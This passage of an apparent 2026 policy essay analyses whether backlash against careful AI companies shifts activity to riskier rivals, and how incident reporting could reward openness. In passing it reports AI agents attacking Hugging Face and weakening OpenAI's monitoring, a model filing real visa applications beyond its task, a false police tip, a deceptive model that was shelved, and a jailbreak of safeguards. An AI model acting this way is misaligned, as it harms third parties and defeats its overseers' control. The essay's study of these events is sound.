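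The public mostly took Anthropic's side. Within hours of the deadline on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president had given millions to a political fund supporting Trump. It grew quickly after the announcement. Its organisers claimed more than a million participants, but that figure included people who had only signed up or shared a message.

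App data are a better guide. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and that new downloads fell 13%. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it became the country's most popular free iPhone app.

These large percentages may reflect a small loss of users. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes ChatGPT on a given day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. OpenAI would lose an extra 0.3% of its app users in a day, and some would come back. In October, the states suing OpenAI still described ChatGPT as having nearly half the American market.

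Claude's gains lasted longer. Anthropic said in March that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. But the company had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February and released popular new products, so the dispute explains only part of the growth. Most of Anthropic's revenue also comes from businesses, which have other reasons for choosing a model.

The campaign also pushed OpenAI towards the position of the company that had refused, which is the opposite of what the third step of the claim predicts. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI amended it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans more explicitly.

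But Anthropic's new users admired it for defying the government over killer robots and spying, not for caution in the sense that matters most to Alexander's argument. Few of them can have compared its safety framework with OpenAI's. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, and new users still arrived four days later.

### Can a company be careless about catastrophic risk and avoid this anger?

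In all these episodes, people could easily picture the harm. They could read a dead boy's messages, or imagine a stranger digitally undressing a photo of them. Even the Pentagon dispute, which had no victims yet, concerned weapons and surveillance, which people already feared. Most people also knew the products well, and anyone angry with OpenAI could delete its app in seconds.

Psychologists have long known that people respond more to a named victim than to statistics about many victims. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars and asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. The possible victims of a future loss of control over AI can't be named, photographed or even reliably counted.

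The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this explanation. Meta and xAI both received an F for existential safety, and they have the two lowest grades among the American companies for current harms. Meta's $18 billion settlement was over teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, and the outcry against xAI was over images, so both concerned current harms. Anger at ordinary harms can therefore hit companies that neglect catastrophic risks, as long as those companies are also careless about ordinary harms and sell something to the public.

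A company could give parents little to complain about and still be reckless. It could check its users' ages, refuse to discuss suicide and never generate an image of a real person, while testing powerful agents in an environment they could escape from.

A company that is careless about hidden risks would still be taking a chance, because those risks do not always stay hidden. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and involved no consumer product, yet California sued within four months. A named victim willing to speak up was enough to get officials' attention. Carelessness about catastrophic risk can cause public anger if it first leads to a smaller accident that outsiders notice, but the first accident they notice may not be small.

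Companies without a public product, such as Safe Superintelligence, have the least to fear from public anger. They have no app that people could delete in protest and no chatbot that could harm teenagers who confide in it. If such a company were reckless, outsiders would probably learn of it only if an employee talked or a model escaped the company's control.

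## If one company is held back, who gains, and does the total risk rise?

If public anger holds back a careful company, the effect on public safety depends on how much of the company's lost business and research moves to its rivals, and on how dangerous that work is when they do it.

### A simple model

Say the pressure costs the careful company D units of activity, which could be sales, users or research. A fraction L of this moves to a less careful rival in the same country, and the rest disappears. Each unit carries a risk of c at the careful company and r at the rival. Risk falls by D × c at the first company and rises by D × L × r at the second, so total risk changes by:

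D × (L × r − c)

Total risk rises only if the share of the careful company's lost activity that moves to its rival is greater than the careful company's risk per unit of activity divided by the rival's. Suppose the careful company loses 10 units of activity, and each unit carries a risk of 1 there and 3 at the rival. Total risk then rises by 5 if half of the lost activity moves to the rival, and falls by 4 if only a fifth does.

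| Rival's risk per unit, compared with the careful company's | Share that must leak before total risk rises |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 83% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 10% |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured c or r for any AI company. The Future of Life Institute's grades can't supply these values, because they don't measure how much riskier a company with an F is than one with a C+. But a move from Anthropic to Google probably belongs near the top of the table, and a move from Anthropic to SpaceX's AI division further down.

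People who disagree about leakage often disagree about c. Someone who admires Anthropic might say its work reduces risk overall because its safety research protects everyone. Then c is negative, and losing some of that work raises the total risk even if no activity moves to a rival. Someone who thinks no company can control a superintelligence would put c close to r and worry about leakage only if nearly all the activity moved.

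So far the model has assumed that the backlash doesn't affect the rival. Suppose it also makes the rival drop 2 units of its own activity, which no other company picks up. Because the rival is three times as dangerous per unit, this removes 6 units of risk, and the rise of 5 in the first example becomes a fall of 1. Light pressure on the rival can therefore offset a lot of leakage.

Pressure can also change how careful a company is. If the careful company has 90 units of activity left and responds to criticism by making each of them 6% less risky, total risk falls by another 5.4, which would also cancel the rise. If the company instead cuts corners to make up for lost time, total risk will be higher than the formula predicts.

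### Leakage in polluting industries

Economists have studied this problem because pollution laws often cover only some of the companies in an industry. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, modelled an industry in which a few companies sell an identical product and each decides how much to make, given what the others make. Each company emits a fixed amount of pollution per unit, and only some have to pay for it.

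When the regulated companies have to pay for their pollution, they cut their output, the price rises, and the exempt companies produce more. Fowlie's equations imply that N exempt companies replace a fraction N/(N + 1) of the lost output, so one replaces half of it and four replace 80%. Suppose the regulated companies all emit the same amount of pollution per unit of output. Total pollution then rises only if a single exempt company emits more than twice that amount per unit, or if four exempt companies emit on average more than 1.25 times that amount.

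If AI worked like this and pressure fell on Anthropic alone, the other four American companies would replace 80% of what Anthropic lost. But they would share the gain equally, so OpenAI and Google, which have the next best safety grades, would together get half.

Fowlie then simulated a limit on greenhouse gases from California's electricity supply. A rule that exempted power stations outside the state cut emissions by about 3%, compared with 9% to 10% for a rule that covered them all. Extra pollution from the exempt stations, known as leakage, cancelled 62% to 65% of the cuts, but total emissions still fell. According to the abstract of Fowlie's published version (2009), the partial rule achieved about a third of the full reduction, at more than twice the cost per ton. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives a rough estimate of 25% to 30% leakage for European steel,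 with the caveat that the true figure could be much higher.

Leakage can also help. Fowlie shows that a rule covering only the dirtier companies can cut pollution more than a rule covering every company, because customers move to the cleaner ones. Similarly, a campaign against the most reckless AI company would send some of its customers to more careful ones.

Several of Fowlie's assumptions fit AI badly. In her model, companies can't become cleaner and no new ones enter, and in the basic version every company has room to expand. AI models also differ in quality, so Claude's customers might not accept Grok as a substitute. The largest difference is that each company's emissions add to total pollution, while the worst dangers of AI may depend mostly on who builds the most capable model.

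### What if the lead changes hands?

If the leading company matters most, public pressure that drives away some of a careful company's customers may do no harm, as long as that company stays in the lead.

Suppose the careful company is three months ahead of its rival. A two-month delay leaves it one month ahead, but a five-month delay puts the rival in front. Dangerous AI then arrives only three months later than it would have, because the rival keeps to its old schedule. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the careful company in front and 15% with the rival in front, the five-month delay gives the public three more months but raises the risk by five percentage points. This is a smaller version of Alexander's choice between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044.

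If the pressure delays the rival too, the careful company's lead changes only by the difference between the two delays. If the careful company started three months ahead, a five-month delay for it and a three-month delay for the rival would leave it one month ahead.

The strongest public models of 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a short delay at one of them would most likely leave another in the lead. Meta or SpaceX could take the lead only if pressure held back all three for longer than their lead over the rest. Open-weight models and startups are also months or more behind, as far as outsiders can tell.

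A shorter lead may be dangerous even if nobody overtakes the leader. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

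Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore gains by overtaking if:

s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can prevent this by setting its safety level to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If public pressure halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although the same team still wins.

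This supports people who worry about the backlash, but the rest of the model doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same preferences and behaves the same way in the same position. No team is inherently more careful than another, so it makes no difference which one leads. Pressure that moved the leader from 0.6 ahead to 0.6 behind would leave the chance of disaster at 40%. The worst outcome is a tie, in which the winner takes no precautions.

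Fewer teams also usually make the race safer. In a version where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two, if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum. A backlash that drove one company out of the race could therefore reduce the risk. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if everyone's capabilities become public. This is a problem for supporters of openness, though the result only covers what companies reveal about their progress and doesn't apply to what they reveal about their failures.

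In the model, caution depends entirely on competition. If Anthropic and xAI differ because of their leaders and staff, the model leaves out the difference the claim is about. If they differ mainly because xAI is behind and trying to catch up, xAI might become more careful after taking the lead.

### Pressure on one link in a supply chain

Rules can also backfire when nobody changes supplier. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. The two share the revenue. The company invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds more.

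In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no rules, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

Suppose a regulator requires only the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The model maker can stop investing in safety, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by doing all the safety work itself. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The model maker's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005.

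A requirement can't backfire in this way if it is at or above the safety level the two companies would have reached anyway. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the model maker and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25. Without the requirement, neither would have risked this, because the specialist would have saved money by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

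Laufer and colleagues model a market with only one maker of AI models, so their analysis can't show whether a careful company's business moves to a reckless one, but it does bear on which companies should face pressure. In their analysis, a weak rule can backfire when it applies only to the company that sells the finished product. California's law on companion chatbots might apply this way when the seller uses another company's model. The lawsuits and investigations of 2026 mostly concerned companies that make their own models. In a numerical example with three companies selling products built on the same model, regulating the model maker alone made all three products slightly safer.

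### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic, a careful company, to briefly withdraw its best products. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

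Public backlash did not cause the order, but the episode is still useful for studying leakage because customers who lose a model they need are in the same position whoever took it away. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government learned of their report. Anthropic says that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

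The best public data on customers come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks what more than 70,000 American businesses pay for. The July figures come from two Chinese-language reports, 方's *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026) and IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). The May figures come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Most of the June figures below are calculated from the change reported for July.

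| Share of Ramp's businesses paying for each company's AI | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Google | Not reported | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| xAI | Not reported | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Anthropic gained more businesses than OpenAI in both months, although its best model was unavailable for more than half of June. xAI, which has the worst safety grade, grew fastest in percentage terms, but its July gain was only about 660 of Ramp's customers. Anthropic was growing too, so nothing suggests that these businesses had left Anthropic.

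The figures could miss a shift in spending, because a business that moved most of its work to OpenAI but kept one Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer. In July, Ramp's businesses spent more on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than on Fable 5, though the two reports differ on how much more. 方 gives Fable 5 11.4% of spending and Sol 23%, while IT之家 puts spending on Fable 5 at about 75% of spending on Sol. The suspension may not explain the difference, because Sol was cheaper and Anthropic changed Fable 5's price several times that month. Ramp's customers are also smaller than average, and its data can miss businesses that get Google's AI as part of a wider subscription.

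By late August, OpenAI was regaining ground among American companies (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Even if the suspension helped cause this, the gain went to the company with the second-best safety grade. If OpenAI's risk per unit of activity were 1.2 times Anthropic's, more than 83% of Anthropic's lost activity would have had to move to OpenAI for total risk to rise.

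Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

Investors mostly stayed with Anthropic after the order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared the firm's forecasts from before and after the order. FutureSearch still expected annual revenue of about $93 billion by May 2027, but it lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by then from 88% to 78%. The lower end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order was lifted. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses. Anthropic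 did price its share sale on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

The rival observers most expected to gain was the Chinese company Zhipu. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhipu launched an open model the day after the suspension. A gain for Zhipu would not be domestic leakage, and Shen gives no customer numbers.

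The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter for Fable 5. The filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging such weaknesses. If Anthropic is right that the weakness was minor, the filter made little difference to risk. The common scale could affect risk more, because it would apply to Anthropic's rivals too.

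### A shelved model and a delayed one

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

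OpenAI's own tests were the direct cause of its decision. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when California was already investigating it, and a company in that position has more to lose from releasing a deceptive model. Backlash may therefore have made OpenAI stricter, as supporters of backlash hope.

OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat over those two months, so rivals may have won some business from it. But the market was also slow, with spending on AI by Ramp's customers rising only 1.65% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). OpenAI also seems to have kept its place at the frontier. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated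 company network in every completed run.

Anthropic then voluntarily delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its smaller-scale research continues.

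The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. If the estimate is right, a short delay at one company hardly changes when the danger arrives. It could have a larger effect on which company leads, because a rival less than six weeks behind could catch up. It is too early to know, since the six weeks are not yet over.

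| Event | Direct cause | Part played by backlash | What domestic rivals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A government order after Amazon's report | None known | Little sign of lost business customers; perhaps some spending |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own safety tests | Possibly stricter standards | Perhaps some business; no clear technical lead |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's own decision | No direct part | Too early to say |

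None of these three events is a clear case of backlash holding a company back, and all were short. They are better evidence of how quickly business moves to competitors when a company stumbles, and in the first two cases little seems to have moved. The clearest shift of customers caused by public anger in 2026 was from ChatGPT to Claude, whose developer had the better safety grade.

### What could keep leakage low?

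When backlash holds back a careful company, a rival may gain something without gaining enough to cancel the benefit. People tend to forget that this leakage is only partial. Grace complains that in arguments about AI, people treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited, so they consider a rule worthless if it misses one dangerous project.

A company's own older models limit how much rivals gain when it is held back. When Fable 5 became unavailable, customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 without signing a new contract.

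A rival's supply of chips also limits how many new customers it can serve, and chips were scarce in 2026. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune. If rivals had room for only a fifth of the activity that a careful company lost, L could not exceed 0.2, and total risk in the first example would fall by 4. A rival could make room by taking chips away from research, but that would slow its next model. Scarcity would limit rivals less if the careful company gave up rented chips, because a rival could then rent them.

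Researchers may matter more than customers, since they carry knowledge that a rival can use immediately. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Some may have moved because Anthropic was growing fast, rather than because they thought it was careful. Still, public anger at a careful company is unlikely to drive engineers who prefer careful employers to a reckless one. Money can outweigh that preference. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI with pay packages reportedly worth as much as $100 million, for reasons unrelated to backlash. Meta later had trouble catching up, which suggests that a company can't gain a rival's lead just by hiring a few of its top researchers.

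Leakage is also lower when a shock affects the whole industry. A customer who leaves Anthropic because the government might switch off its models has little reason to switch to OpenAI, which the same government has asked to limit a release. Anthropic argued in June that the standard behind the order would essentially halt new frontier models at every company. If the nonprofits' lawsuit succeeded, it would restrain all five companies.

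Business customers are the weakest barrier to rivals gaining when one company is held back. Begeek reports that companies switch easily between models according to performance, price and rules on data. A company that already pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can move its work from one to the other in an afternoon.

The barriers also weaken with time. A rival can't build a data centre in three weeks, and most customers will wait that long. Over three years, the rival can build several, investors can back new companies, and researchers' contracts run out. A lasting handicap for one company, such as a court order that restricted only OpenAI's testing, would probably cause much more leakage than anything that happened in 2026.

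## Can scrutiny be designed so that openness is not penalised?

An AI company that learns of an incident before anyone else gains by staying silent if reporting would hurt it more than being caught would, after accounting for the chance that it is never caught. Lawmakers can reduce the harm companies suffer for reporting, increase the penalties for concealment, or make exposure more likely.

Suppose reporting a minor incident costs a company 10, made up of 4 in bad publicity, 4 in fines and lawsuits, and 2 in staff time. If it doesn't report the incident, it has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost it 20. These figures are invented to illustrate what the main remedies would do.

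| Remedy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| A duty to report, with a fine of 50 for concealment | 10 | 10% × 70 = 7 |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | 6 | 2 |
| Reduced penalties for prompt reports | 6 | 2 |
| Independent investigators or protected whistleblowers, who raise the chance of exposure to 40% | 10 | 40% × 20 = 8 |
| Reduced penalties and investigators | 6 | 8 |
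| A duty to report and investigators | 10 | 40% × 70 = 28 |

In this example, no remedy works alone, but some pairs do. A duty to report could work alone if the fine were above 80, but if the chance of exposure were only 1%, the fine would have to exceed 980. Heavy fines are therefore a poor substitute for a real chance of exposure.

Requiring every capable developer to report also prevents any one of them from standing out for having done so. British laboratories benefited in the same way when they began as a group to speak openly about animal research.

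### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database.

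A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It applies to individuals, not airlines.

NASA has received more than two million reports. The main American passenger airlines and their regional partners went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Aircraft, warning systems and training also improved over the decades, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed to this record.

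The crash that ended this run showed that collecting information is not enough to prevent accidents. An army helicopter and a regional jet collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it in time.

### Polluters who confess

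Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain. A company that finds a violation through its own regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the entire punitive part of its fine. If it found the violation some other way, it can still avoid 75% of it. The EPA may still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

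Suppose a company saved $200,000 by neglecting its equipment and faced a punitive fine of $1 million. It would pay $1.2 million if the EPA caught it, $450,000 if it found the problem by chance and reported it, and $200,000 if it found the problem through its own audits and reported it.

The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that a regulator or plaintiff would have uncovered anyway. It binds only the EPA, so a polluter's neighbours can still sue.

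By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed their own violations at more than 2,700 sites. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that these violations were typically minor compared with the ones EPA inspectors found, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, however, found in 2011 that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. The policy may not have caused all of this improvement, because companies that already intended to improve may have been more willing to report themselves.

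Short and Toffel also found that sites were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected them or singled out their industry for attention. Lenient treatment therefore seems to encourage self-reporting most when a company thinks the regulator might catch it.

On similar terms, OpenAI would have earned no discount for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face discovered it first. OpenAI would probably have missed the deadline for reporting the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Anthropic might have earned a discount for the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic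 detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

But the model had sent the tip in July. A company that never checks what its agents have done can easily meet a deadline that starts at discovery, so any discount for reporting needs to come with a duty to check.

### What GovAI proposes

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The paper argues that current laws fail to ensure that companies report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that other developers learn from them. Fischer and Presta's survey supports the first claim. They conclude that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the reporting threshold in California, New York or Illinois.

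GovAI's first two recommendations would widen the duty to report to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. A wider duty would leave companies less room to decide that an embarrassing event did not count.

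Other recommendations would make it harder to hide an incident. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make their agents easier to trace, so that victims could tell whose agent had attacked them. Serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. Developers would also have to plan a fix, and regulators would check that they carried it out and would share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

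GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which would protect a company from some penalties if it reports candidly and early. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024. It also suggested that companies joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith.

A duty to report does not guarantee a useful report. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI also points out that European rules do not require an independent investigation.

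Reports from outside the companies could fill some of the gaps. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other industries and proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. A company is less likely to stay silent about an incident if the people affected can report it themselves.

### The federal process

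The federal government began to build its own reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed another mistake. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

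This incident prompted the White House to order developers to disclose incidents immediately, the first action of its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

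Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing the system labs will use to report. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but new laws or rules did not come up at their meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The next day three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition would fit the Hugging Face attack, and probably the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, much better than California's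 law does. But companies face no fine for ignoring the practices.

Congress could make reporting compulsory nationwide, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced the same month, is meant to improve how the government tracks AI incidents.

The federal process also lacks the separation that persuaded pilots to trust NASA. Michael's department ordered Claude removed from its systems in March, and he has threatened to use export controls against laboratories that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the government's main AI testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White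 House office. A company might reasonably fear that its report would be used against it in a political dispute. In June a report about a weakness in Fable 5 led the government to force the model offline. However, officials with power can respond quickly to a dangerous incident, which NASA can't do.

The administration may be trying to reassure companies. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company, and its news page cites one unnamed official, so the report needs better confirmation. A month earlier, Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. The two policies could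 work together if agencies were lenient with companies that reported incidents and harsh with those they caught not reporting them. But federal agencies can't promise that California or a private plaintiff won't sue.

Confidential reports also leave the public uninformed, so customers can't avoid companies with careless records. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and that the White House planned to keep the framework itself private.

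NASA's solution of publishing reports without names would work badly for AI. Removing names can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but readers could easily guess which of five laboratories had lost control of 1,200 agents. A regulator could still require companies to notify anyone their models had affected. It could also publish each company's number of incidents after a fixed delay, while keeping technical details confidential.

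### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the laboratories

A company has less reason to hide an incident if independent people are already watching. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access to a laboratory's systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

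Two early trials suggest that this can work for AI. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis.

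Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers if the removals affected the report's conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board, and eventually to the government if the board did nothing.

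Evaluators could make the penalty for disclosure worse if only some companies let them in. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea, while Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed only general support. If evaluators worked only at Anthropic and OpenAI, journalists would regularly have faults to report at those two companies and nothing comparable at their rivals. A law that required evaluators at every frontier developer would avoid this.

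Employees can also expose what a company hides, if they are not afraid of losing their jobs. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Mikita Balesni, who was also fired, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, reports his account.

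Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. California's law might not help them. It protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Legislators could add outside evaluators, who are not currently listed.

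### When protection goes too far

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for AI disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

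Critics objected that this would shield negligence, since carelessness usually counts as recklessness only when a company consciously ignored a serious risk. Under the bill, a developer that published its safety reports but carelessly skipped an important test could have contributed to a disaster and owed the victims nothing. Supporters could reply that fear of ruinous lawsuits discourages companies from testing. But a safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using test results against a company while preserving its duty to take care.

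In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California for a different kind of safe harbour. It wanted the state to treat companies that followed certain federal and international frameworks as complying with state law. *The Safe Harbor Trap* objected that some of these frameworks were voluntary, so California would give up rules it could enforce.

| Scheme | What earns protection | What the company or person avoids | Main exclusions |
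|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting | Reporting within ten days | A fine or suspension | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations |
| EPA policy | Finding, reporting and fixing a violation | Some or all of the punitive fine | Serious harm, repeat violations |
| OpenAI's request to California | Following other frameworks | Separate compliance with state law | None in the basic request |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Publishing safety reports | Liability for the largest disasters | Intentional or reckless harm |

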